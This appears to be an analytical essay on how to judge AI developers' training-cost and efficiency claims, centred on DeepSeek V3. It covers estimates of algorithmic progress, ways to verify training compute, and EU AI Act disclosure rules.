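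MiniMax's figure is easy to check. Three weeks on 512 chips is 258,000 GPU-hours, so the figure works out to $2.07 per GPU-hour. But it covers only a small part of the model's cost. Before the reinforcement learning, MiniMax trained its existing base model, which has 46 billion active parameters, on another 7.5 trillion tokens. Assuming six FLOP per active parameter per token and V3's speed per chip, that step would take about 1.7 million GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, it would cost $3.4 million, over six times the announced amount.

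The $4.6 million for Kimi K2 Thinking may cover only its base model, K2, and leave out the training that turned K2 into a reasoning model. Moonshot trained K2, which has 32 billion active parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens. The same calculation gives 2.4 million GPU-hours, or $4.8 million, so CNBC's source may have passed on a V3-style estimate for the base model.

The price customers pay to use a model does not measure what it cost to train. DeepSeek charges twice as much for V4.1-Flash at peak hours as at other times, although the model and its training cost are the same. According to Franzen, the lowest rate, $0.003 per million tokens, applies only off-peak and only to input the system has recently processed and stored. New input costs 50 times as much.

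DeepSeek's move away from publishing training costs is what one would expect if companies published only flattering numbers. But DeepSeek had other reasons to say less after V3, whose cost table had drawn accusations about smuggled chips and copied models. Outsiders can't tell these motives apart without the missing figures.

Estimates for a whole industry can have the same bias. Li (2026), in *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals*, reports that the bank UBS estimates leading Chinese models may cost about a tenth as much to train as comparable foreign ones. Li does not name the models compared or describe the method. If UBS relied on costs that developers chose to publish, its ratio would be too favourable to the companies that published low figures.

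### Secrecy hides real progress

Secrecy biases the public record in the opposite direction. A company that publishes a better training method gives its competitors the same saving, so it has reason to keep its best methods to itself. OpenAI, for example, did not explain which techniques produced GPT-4.5's tenfold gain. Epoch AI estimated that the leading American companies were six months ahead in software efficiency, which also implies progress that their publications did not show.

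A company can exaggerate each gain it publishes and still understate its total progress by keeping other gains secret. Suppose it finds six improvements that each reduce the compute needed by a true factor of 1.3, for a combined factor of 4.8. It publishes two of them and, because of weak baselines and lucky measurements, reports a factor of 1.5 for each. Multiplying the published gains gives 2.25, less than half the true total.

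For a developer deciding whether to adopt a published method, exaggerated gains matter more than the methods other companies keep secret, which don't affect the decision. The history of Muon suggests that the developer should expect a smaller saving than the inventors reported, and run its own comparison at the largest scale it can afford.

Secrecy matters more for estimates of how fast the best developers are improving. Public results are a poor guide to their total progress because some gains are inflated and others are never published, and it isn't clear which has the larger effect. If companies become more secretive over time, the public record could show a slowdown that never happened.

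Both biases make the announcing company look more likely to have overtaken its rivals, because its reported gain is probably too large and the baseline omits the rivals' unpublished gains.

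## What does one announcement reveal about algorithmic progress?

V3 needed about an eleventh of the compute that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Even if that ratio is accurate, it doesn't show how much training methods had improved, because it also depends on the data, on help from other models and on how efficient Llama was. Researchers who estimate progress across the whole field from hundreds of models still disagree widely about the yearly rate.

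### The multiplier as a function

Developers usually quote the compute multiplier as a single number. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define it more carefully, as a function of the compute budget C:

performance of the old method with compute C = performance of the new method with compute C ÷ f(C)

If the old method needs 10^24 FLOP to reach some score and the new one needs 2.5 × 10^23, then f(10^24) is 4. "Method" covers everything except the amount of compute, including the model's design, the optimizer and how the developer divides compute between parameters and tokens.

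A single number fully describes the improvement only if the multiplier f is the same at every compute budget C. If f grows with C, a multiplier measured on small models is too low for large ones. If the old method stops improving at some level of performance, f is undefined once the new method passes that level, because no amount of compute would let the old method catch up.

Llama was trained with C = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and V3 with C ÷ f(C) = 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP, so f(C) is about 11.5 if the two models are equally good. This is the value of f at only one budget, and it compares Meta's entire recipe with DeepSeek's.

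### One equation, several unknowns

A simple way to break up the ratio is

11.5 = new methods × better data × help from other models × inefficiency of the baseline

The last factor is how much more compute Meta used than the best methods of July 2024 would have required. Many combinations of the four give the right product. The numbers below are invented:

| New methods | Better data | Help from other models | Inefficiency of the baseline | Product |
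|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 11.5 |
| 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 11.5 |
| 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 11.5 |

Every row fits the 11.5 equally well, even though DeepSeek made a major advance in the top row and invented nothing useful in the bottom one. Statisticians call this an identification problem, and measuring the 11.5 more precisely wouldn't solve it.

Comparisons with other models can narrow the range. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B roughly matched Llama with about a fifth of the compute, so the baseline's inefficiency may account for a factor of about 5, which would leave a factor of 2.4 for everything else. But Alibaba's data may have been better than Meta's, in which case better data would explain part of that factor of 5.

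Economists have a similar difficulty with productivity. They measure how much an economy's output grew, subtract what extra labour and capital explain, and attribute the rest to technology. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress in the same way, with the model

capability = A × training compute

and then treat A as the quality of the algorithms. Anything that improves a model without adding to its measured compute ends up in A.

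Comparing training compute can be misleading when a small model is distilled from a larger "teacher" model. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), the researcher Anson Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Someone who knew only the two compute totals would infer that the method was about 33 times more efficient, because the usual count leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

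### Eleven-fold in five months

Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and DeepSeek released V3 in December. If the whole 11-fold saving had come from progress during those five months, the yearly rate would be

11^(12/5) ≈ 316

At that speed, a training run that cost $100 million one year would cost about $300,000 the next. Amodei guesses that costs fall fourfold a year, which would mean a saving of only 1.8-fold in five months and leave a factor of about 6 to be explained by other causes. His rate also includes better chips, an advantage V3 didn't have over Llama, so the expected saving from methods alone is even smaller.

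Most of that factor of 6 must come from the choice of baseline or from techniques that already existed. DeepSeek had already combined a mixture of many small experts with latent attention in its V2 model, which it released in May 2024, two months before Llama 3.1. The five months between Llama 3.1 and V3 are therefore a poor measure of how long DeepSeek's methods took to develop.

The yearly rate changes enormously with the model on the other side of the comparison:

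| Baseline | Released before V3 | Compute relative to V3 | Implied yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5 months | 11 | about 300-fold |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 3 months | 2.4 | about 33-fold |
| GPT-4 | 21 months | 6.4 | about 2.9-fold |

V3 was better than all three, so each rate is somewhat too low. GPT-4's compute is also an outside estimate. But these errors are small next to the hundredfold spread, most of which comes from dividing by very short intervals. Anson Ho found a more extreme case, in which OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and reached similar performance with about a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, that is a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, a year.

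### Fitting a trend to hundreds of models

Using many models over many years avoids the worst of this. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text, mostly from Wikipedia. They started from a known scaling law for the training loss:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model can get below, and the other letters are constants. The researchers then assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and data, and that this effect grows exponentially with the calendar year. They estimated the size of the effect by fitting the formula to the models.

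In the researchers' preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. A halving time of eight months means a 2.8-fold gain a year. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold, although no comparison in the dataset showed a gain as large as 10,000-fold. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, and the researchers attributed 60% to 95% of the performance improvement to scaling.

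The researchers warn that their approach can't give reliable figures for short periods or particular innovations, which are what an announcement like DeepSeek's is about. The approach also can't separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data. The researchers couldn't easily separate the effects of new methods from those of scale either, because developers had tended to introduce new methods and larger models at the same time.

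Another weakness is that the result depends on the performance level chosen. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how quickly the compute needed to classify images at a fixed accuracy had fallen. At 60% accuracy it halved every 7.7 months, or about threefold a year. At 88%, close to the best models of the time, it halved every 0.67 months, which would be about 250,000-fold a year. Comparisons between leading models tend to use the high end of the scale, where few models exist and small differences in date affect the result most.

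### Developers choose their own budgets

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised a deeper objection to the 2024 study, whose formula uses the same value for the quality of every developer's methods in a given year. But some developers have better methods than others, and they decide how much data and compute to use after learning from smaller experiments how good their methods are.

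Suppose a company with excellent methods can beat its rivals with a modest amount of data and stops there. Its model then does surprisingly well for its size. A statistical fit that can't see the better methods will conclude that data matters less than it does. Since datasets grew over the years, the fit will also credit the passage of time with improvements that came from more data. In Whitfill's simplified version of the model,

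rate of progress = β_year ÷ β

where β_year measures how quickly the loss falls with time and β how quickly it falls with more data. If β is too small, the rate comes out too high.

The fit can also underestimate progress. If the companies with the best methods also have the most data, it attributes some of the methods' gains to data. Whitfill simulated both cases with the dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study. When methods truly improved by 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between good methods and large datasets produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%.

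Some evidence suggests that the bias was actually upward. Experiments that hold the method fixed put β at around 0.37, while the 2024 study estimated 0.04. The ratio suggests that the study overstated the rate of progress about ninefold. If that correction applied to the whole result, compute requirements would halve about every six years, and methods would improve only about 1.12-fold a year.

Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and it should carry limited weight. The 2024 study attributed its low value to the scale of the models in its dataset. The experimental value is also uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues use 0.28, from an earlier fit, which would reduce the factor from nine to seven. Still, Anson Ho, whose study the objection targets, called it potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

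This problem is worse when only two models are compared. DeepSeek and Meta had different numbers of chips and different reasons for choosing their budgets, and two data points are too few to correct for those differences.

### Looking for the gains by experiment

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the 22,000-fold gain with controlled experiments, which don't depend on what developers happened to choose. They began with a small Transformer of 3.6 million parameters. Transformers are the attention-based design behind nearly all language models since the late 2010s. They then replaced one component at a time with an older or alternative version and measured how much this changed the compute needed to reach the same loss.

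The largest efficiency gain from a single change was 1.87-fold. It came from moving normalization, the step that keeps numbers in a moderate range, from after each layer's calculations to before them. Replacing a simpler optimizer with AdamW improved efficiency 1.67-fold, and a better way of encoding each token's position improved it 1.44-fold. Different learning-rate schedules changed the result by less than 5%.

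The combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains. When the researchers modernised four components of an early Transformer at once, it became only 1.33 times as efficient, although the product of the separate gains was 3.55. Including the switch from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to Transformers, the measured gain was 7.9-fold and the product was 21.7-fold. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't suit the old engine, so the test would overstate the modern engine's importance. A developer that multiplies its ablation results can therefore exaggerate its progress, even if each result is accurate.

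Including rough figures from other studies for sparse designs (2-fold), data (3-fold) and ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6-fold) raised the total from 7.9-fold to about 76-fold. The 22,000-fold figure is still about 290 times larger.

### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues think scale explains most of the difference. They trained Transformers and LSTMs of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each design:

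Early Transformer: loss = 1.9 + 74.9 × C^−0.089

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^−0.067

The Transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows, so its advantage widens. Within the range of the experiments, a modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at a high loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower one.

Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023, and combining them with the other estimates gives a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold over LSTMs. The switch to Transformers contributes a factor of 352. Another factor of 3.7 comes from correcting an influential 2020 rule that had led developers to build models too large for the amount of text they used. The remaining factor of about 2.6 comes from sparse designs and the small improvements that work equally well at every scale.

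When f changes with scale, the multiplier also depends on which design's compute budget it refers to. On these curves, an early Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP matches an LSTM trained with about 1,400 times as much, while an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP matches a Transformer trained with only about 230 times less. A developer that reports a multiplier without specifying the budget can thus be off by a factor of six without any measurement error.

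The extrapolation is very long. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of the 2023 budget. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% moves the total from 3,360 to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860, even when the curve must match the result at 10^16 FLOP. Better settings for the LSTMs could also narrow the gap, since researchers have spent far less time learning how to scale them.

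Gundlach and colleagues' figure is also further from the 2024 study's than it looks. They compare their 3,360-fold gain with the older 22,000-fold gain and call the remaining gap 6.5-fold, treating both gains as totals for 2012 to 2023. But the 22,000-fold gain covers only 2014 to 2023. Eleven years at 2.8-fold a year would come to roughly 90,000-fold, and the gap would be closer to 28-fold.

So the experiments don't establish how fast methods improved. They do give good evidence that an improvement can depend on scale, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates with an extreme alternative to the usual model:

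capability = the smaller of A and training compute, × training compute

With 10 units of compute, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A to 20 does not increase capability further until compute also grows. The work describes Gundlach and colleagues' case against the usual model as conclusive, which is too strong a claim for experiments on such small models.

### The same models, two rates of progress

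When efficiency gains depend on scale, the same series of models can show different yearly rates of progress depending on the reference method. If a company built a larger sparse Transformer every year without changing its method, its multiplier relative to LSTMs would rise by about 63% a year in Gundlach and colleagues' calculation, because larger models benefit more from the Transformer's steeper curve. The multiplier relative to dense Transformers would stay at 2, so its growth rate would be zero.

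The figure of 2 for sparse designs is probably too low for a model like V3. Under Ant Group's formula, the gain over dense models grows with the compute budget and reaches about 11 at V3's budget. If that is right, even a multiplier measured against dense Transformers would rise as budgets grew. A developer could train a two-year-old sparse recipe with ten times the compute and truthfully announce a larger multiplier without having invented anything.

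### How much of the progress is data?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested datasets in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), which Gundlach and colleagues did not do. They took one public training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on the combinations, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The largest runs used 10^19 FLOP.

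Better data had cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better recipes had cut it 3.7-fold. Moving from the oldest recipe and data to the newest cut it 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. That is less than the 44-fold cut that multiplying 12 by 3.7 would give, so these gains overlap too. Patel and Han found that data and recipes contributed almost independently to benchmark scores, but that doesn't mean their compute multipliers can be multiplied.

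The experiment probably overstates the effect of data. Small models have less capacity to spare for poor text than large ones, and many changes to the recipes were meant to keep very large runs stable. Patel and Han make both points themselves. Gundlach and colleagues also cite evidence of a smaller effect, a large study in which most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another. V3's training data is secret, and under either estimate a difference in data could account for all of the 2.4-fold gap left over in the comparison with Qwen.

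Anson Ho thinks data explains much of the measured progress across the field. His best guess is that overall efficiency, including post-training, improves tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 50-fold. He tested that guess by comparing V3 with OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. At a tenfold yearly rate, V3 would be about a million times as efficient. He found a gain that large hard to explain by the differences in design. He suggested better data and scale-dependent methods as the main causes, but was not convinced that even these account for all of it.

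More benchmark data has not settled the rate of algorithmic progress. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues estimated it in several ways. Epoch AI's summary lists central values of 6-, 10- and 20-fold a year from that study. Ho and colleagues had too few models at different budgets to test whether the gains depended on scale.

These rates can be applied to the five months between Llama and V3:

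| Source of the rate | Gain per year | Expected saving in five months | Unexplained part of the 11-fold saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study with Whitfill's factor of nine | 1.12 | 1.05 | 10.5 |
| Patel and Han | 1.57 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 1.4 | 8.1 |
| 2024 study | 2.8 | 1.5 | 7.1 |
| Amodei | 4 | 1.8 | 6.2 |
| Anson Ho's best guess | 10 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| Top of Anson Ho's range | 50 | 5.1 | 2.2 |

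The rates measure somewhat different things, so they shouldn't be averaged. None of them accounts for the whole 11-fold saving, and the rest is specific to these two models. On a logarithmic scale, the top of Anson Ho's range accounts for about two-thirds of the saving, his best guess for 40%, and the other rates for a quarter or less.

### Does V3 show progress without more compute?

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* infers from V3 that models could keep improving without more computing power, and concludes that limits on chip exports can't prevent all progress.

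The paper's classification of innovations weakens the inference from V3. It separates innovations that help at every scale from those that help mainly with a lot of compute, and it puts mixture-of-experts designs in the second group, with their largest benefits above 10^23 FLOP. V3 used 33 times that amount. Its saving is therefore evidence of what a developer can do with thousands of modern chips, but little evidence of what a developer can do with only a few. The paper also quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

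A narrower version of the argument holds. If every company had to keep its existing chips, some could still build better models by adopting methods others already use. Meta, for example, could have trained a model at least as good as V3 with a small part of Llama's budget. But a company can switch from a dense design to a sparse one only once. How far models would improve after that depends on discoveries nobody has made yet, which can't be estimated from V3.

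The paper's experiments with nanoGPT, a small open program for training language models, are better evidence. Combining several innovations that help at every scale gave a gain of up to 3.5-fold, while the scale-dependent ones made small models worse. Gundlach and colleagues got only 1.33-fold from four changes of their own, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but both tests found some improvement without extra compute. More recently, Anson Ho observed that capabilities had risen over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which he attributes mainly to better data. Export limits can slow progress without stopping it, and this conclusion doesn't depend on the 11-fold ratio.

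### Google DeepMind's account of its own pace

Developers know their own data, budgets and baselines, so they could in principle answer these questions better than outsiders. In October 2026, the same month as Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google DeepMind described its pace unusually directly. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that the laboratory had found no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

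A capability index has the same unknowns as a compute multiplier. It can rise because of better methods, better data, more compute or a larger staff, and outsiders have to rely on Google's account of which of these lifted Argon above the trend. A steady rise in the index doesn't rule out faster research either. If AI tools doubled the number of experiments while useful ideas became twice as hard to find, the index would rise at the same rate as before.

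The laboratory's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, soon emphasized something different. Morris (2026), in *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها* ("DeepMind: our AI models develop themselves"), reported on an interview with him for the Financial Times at the end of November. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The two statements are compatible if AI had taken over work that people used to do without changing the overall rate of progress. They could also reflect a real acceleration between October and November, or the difference between a technical assessment and an interview about a company's prospects. Deciding among these explanations would require the index itself, with the compute and data used for each model on it.

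## What would it take to verify such a claim?

Most of the open questions about V3 concern records that only DeepSeek has, such as the training data, the cluster's logs and a list of experiments. The table ranks six kinds of check by how much of a developer's computing they cover.

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic on published figures | The stated run is physically possible | Whether the stated tokens and hours are true |
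| Peer review | The written account satisfies experts who can ask questions | Whether the developer's records match the account |
| Released code and speed measurements | Similar chips can reach the stated speed | How long the run lasted |
| Full release of data, checkpoints and logs | The stated run produces the released model | Experiments, discarded runs and teacher models |
| Audited accounts | The company spent no more than a certain sum on computing | How much of that sum went to one model |
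| Inspection of cluster records | How the developer used every chip it declared | Chips it did not declare |

Accounts rank above a full release only because they cover the whole company. They reveal far less about a single run.

Peer review goes further than checking the arithmetic because referees can question the developer. DeepSeek's R1 was probably the first major language model to be peer reviewed, according to Scientific American, and DeepSeek added technical details in response to the referees, including the kinds of data it had used. But referees normally judge the manuscript and the authors' replies, not logs from the training cluster, so peer review doesn't confirm the training cost DeepSeek reported for R1.

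A team with H800s can time DeepSeek's released code, but even a perfect match with the reported speed would confirm only the number of tokens processed per GPU-hour. The test would not reveal whether a developer had trained on twice as many tokens as it stated.

### A training run that outsiders can repeat

Developers can release much more. The research institute Ai2 published the training data, code, logs and checkpoints (copies of the parameters saved during training) for its models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The larger model's pre-training used 5.5 trillion tokens and about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of V3's total.

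Ettinger and colleagues cite DeepSeek's $5.576 million as an example of how developers usually report costs, and give the elapsed time instead. (One of them is Nathan Lambert, who had criticised that way of pricing V3.) About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on a cluster of 1,024 H100s:

1,024 chips × 56 days × 24 hours ≈ 1.38 million GPU-hours, or $2.75 million at $2 an hour

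This total includes crashes, evaluations and trial runs during post-training. In the first stage, for example, the team tried four learning rates at once, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. Those trials took 37,000 GPU-hours, over seven times what DeepSeek lists for all of V3's post-training.

The published details also show how much time a long run can lose. At its full speed of 1,960 tokens per second per GPU, Ai2's model would have needed about 780,000 GPU-hours to train on 5.5 trillion tokens. Training actually took 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and 35 days on 1,024, or 977,000 GPU-hours, so interruptions and slowdowns added about 25%. DeepSeek's total for V3 may leave such losses out. If V3 lost time at the same rate, its pre-training took 3.3 million GPU-hours instead of 2.664 million. DeepSeek's cluster may have been more reliable than Ai2's, but confirming that would require a log of the run.

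Even this unusually open account gives no figure for the cost of research. The $2.75 million excludes the team's work developing its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. It also excludes a further 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 chips, which produced the flagship model, Olmo 3.1 Think. Those 21 days would add about $226,000.

If a developer releases its intermediate checkpoints and training data, outsiders can repeat parts of the run. They can load a checkpoint, train it on the same text in the same order and see whether they arrive at the next one. For its first open model, described in *OLMo* (2024), Ai2 released more than 500 checkpoints, saved every 1,000 steps, and tools for reproducing the order of the data. At that spacing, repeating one interval of the 32-billion-parameter model would take roughly 1,100 GPU-hours and cost $2,300. A sceptic wouldn't need to repeat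 every interval. If a developer had faked a tenth of them, testing 20 at random would have an 88% chance of catching at least one fake and would cost about $45,000.

Few developers make such tests possible. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

### Proving that there was no more computing

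To support an efficiency claim, a developer has to prove that it used no more compute than it reported, because it benefits from understating the total. This requires accounting for every chip it could have used, which is harder than proving that it did some computing by showing the results.

A developer could hide computing by training on more tokens than it declares, or by starting from a model it had already trained in private. Either would make the method look more efficient than it is. The developer might also train ten models and describe only the best, or use a lot of undeclared computing on experiments and teacher models. The stated run would then be genuine, but development as a whole would have taken much more computing.

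*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021) sets out the basic scheme for certifying a training run. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, a record of the data used between them and auxiliary information such as the optimizer's state. A verifier then reruns the training between some of the checkpoints, as outsiders can with Olmo. The results won't match exactly because small rounding differences build up, so the verifier accepts small deviations and rejects large ones. A valid proof implies that the developer did the computing needed to obtain the model.

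The scheme was designed partly to settle disputes over who owns a model. In such a dispute, a cheat claims to have done more computing than it did, whereas a developer that exaggerates its efficiency claims to have done less. The scheme can still support part of an efficiency claim. If a genuine chain of checkpoints leads from random initial weights to the released ones, the declared run was enough to produce the model, even if the developer also did computing it didn't declare.

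*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust for training data, points out that a developer could train on private data first and on the trust's data afterwards, so the verifier has to make sure that the first checkpoint is untrained. A dishonest developer could also forge a chain of checkpoints that ends at weights it obtained in another way. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists two unsolved tasks, making proofs practical for very large models and making them resistant to cheating.

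*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a proof of training data as any procedure by which a developer can convince a verifier of what data produced a set of weights. In one of the paper's methods, the developer commits in advance to the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training, so it can't pick a convenient one later. Another method relies on a model being temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. A verifier can look for this effect in each checkpoint to test whether the model trained on the declared text. In the paper's experiments, these methods caught every attack then known from research on proof-of-learning.

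Developers may refuse to show a verifier their data and checkpoints. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it, could in principle solve this. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), researchers have begun to formalise and prototype such proofs for training. In a system called ZkAudit, the developer commits to a dataset and a set of weights, proves that training on the dataset produced the weights, and can later answer an auditor's questions about both. Another system in the survey handles decision trees, which are far simpler than language models. A proof for a training run of V3's size is still a long way off.

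Even a perfect proof would cover only the run that the developer submits. A company that trained ten models could submit an honest proof for one and keep quiet about the other nine. Limiting the rest requires a count of all its chips:

undisclosed GPU-hours ≤ chips × hours available − GPU-hours documented

DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s could supply 17.9 million GPU-hours in a year, and V3's final run used 2.8 million of them. An inspector would have to trace the other 15.1 million through the cluster's job records, then establish whether DeepSeek had used any other chips. Audited accounts would help, since they record purchases and rental bills, and prospectuses like those of MiniMax and Z.ai already give company-wide totals. But DeepSeek shares chips with High-Flyer, so its own accounts might not show all the hardware it could use. The best available check therefore combines job records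 with both companies' accounts, though it could miss chips that appear in neither.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to document some of this information but does not require them to publish it. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to keep technical documentation. National authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can request it. *Annex XI*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, lists the required contents, including training compute, training time and energy consumption.

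V3 might be exempt from the duty to document compute. The duty doesn't apply to models under a free and open-source licence unless they pose a systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 FLOP. V3's pre-training used a third of that. If its licence meets the Act's conditions, DeepSeek doesn't have to document V3's compute for the AI Office unless the Commission designates the model as a systemic risk on other grounds. A developer can therefore avoid the duty by understating its compute, although V3's true total would have to be three times the stated one to exceed the threshold. Models on the market before 2 August 2025, including V3, have until August 2027 to comply.

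The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what to count. They aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. When judging whether a model poses a systemic risk, developers should add up the compute that contributed to its capabilities, including the generation of private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 examples and keeps 10, all 100 count. Applied to V3, the rules would give:

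| Computing behind V3 | In DeepSeek's cost table | In the Commission's count |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, context extension and post-training | Yes | Yes |
| Generating the 1.5 million post-training examples | Probably not | Yes, including rejected examples |
| Training the earlier R1 and the specialist models | No | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No | No |
| Evaluating the model | Not stated | No |

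The Commission's count would therefore be close to DeepSeek's. Because the threshold is meant to identify powerful models rather than measure what they cost, the count leaves out experiments that help "only through lessons learnt by humans" and teacher models, which are two of the largest omissions for an efficiency claim.

The guidelines also allow a 30% error in the developer's estimate. An estimate that accurate is enough to identify a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B, but the error could hide the whole saving from an optimizer like Muon. Developers can calculate compute from chip time and utilisation or from the model's design. For dense models, the guidelines give the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, using total parameters. Applying that rule to V3, which isn't dense, would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, 18 times too much and well above the threshold.

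### Who may see the figures

The *Model Documentation Form*, part of a voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act, asks for different levels of detail for different readers:

| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Training time | Days elapsed and chip-days, to one significant figure | A range, such as 1 to 3 months | Nothing |
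| Size of the training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |

One significant figure is imprecise. DeepSeek could record V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours (about 116,000 chip-days) on the form as 1 × 10^5 chip-days, but that entry would also fit anything from about 2.3 million to 3.6 million GPU-hours.

The authorities must keep what they receive confidential, and the AI Office may request only what it strictly needs for its legal tasks. Under the *Transparency Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, companies that sign the code keep each version of the documentation for ten years after a model's release. The code only encourages them to consider publishing it.

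Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a recall and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows evaluators to request access to a model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, along with all the access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can appoint independent experts, who must protect business secrets. The regulation does not expressly mention training logs or training clusters, but its list of possible access is open-ended.

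*Article 92* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, allows evaluations to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. An inspector could examine training records if a developer's documentation looked false, but has no general mandate to determine whether a model was cheap to train. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission's first use of its powers concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

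American state laws are even less useful for checking efficiency claims. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, about 30 times V3's total. It and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, mainly concern safety frameworks and incident reports. Neither appears to require developers to publish a model's training compute or cost.

### What companies disclose on their own

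Voluntary disclosure is patchy. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of openness, nine of them about compute. The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may reflect a harder test, since many indicators changed, and the addition of DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed training compute of 6 × 10^23 FLOP for the 2024 edition but gave no figure for the 2025 one.

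Companies averaged only 26% on the compute indicators. Only IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, disclosed both the compute of the final training run and a total that included research. DeepSeek, which drew the most suspicion over its training cost, came third on these indicators with 44%, although its overall score was mediocre.

### A minimum disclosure for efficiency claims

Outsiders don't need a full release to judge an efficiency claim much better than they can now. Six items would cover most of what people disputed about V3:

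| Item | What a developer should state | What DeepSeek stated for V3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | Chip type and reserved hours for each stage, including interruptions, with any price given separately | Hours for each stage, probably without interruptions |
| Tokens | Tokens processed in each stage, including repeats, and active parameters | 14.8 trillion in pre-training, 37 billion active parameters |
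| Precision | Number formats used, and the peak speed behind any utilisation figure | 8-bit for most multiplications, with utilisation published months later |
| Baseline | An older method tuned with equal effort, on the same data, with its compute | Small-scale tests of individual components, but none of the whole recipe |
| Experiments | Total GPU-hours for research and failed runs | Excluded, without a figure |
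| Teacher models | Every model whose outputs the developer deliberately used, how much it used, and the compute of its own teachers | An earlier R1 and V2.5, without their compute |

GPU-hours, tokens and precision make the arithmetic possible, and DeepSeek did well on all three.

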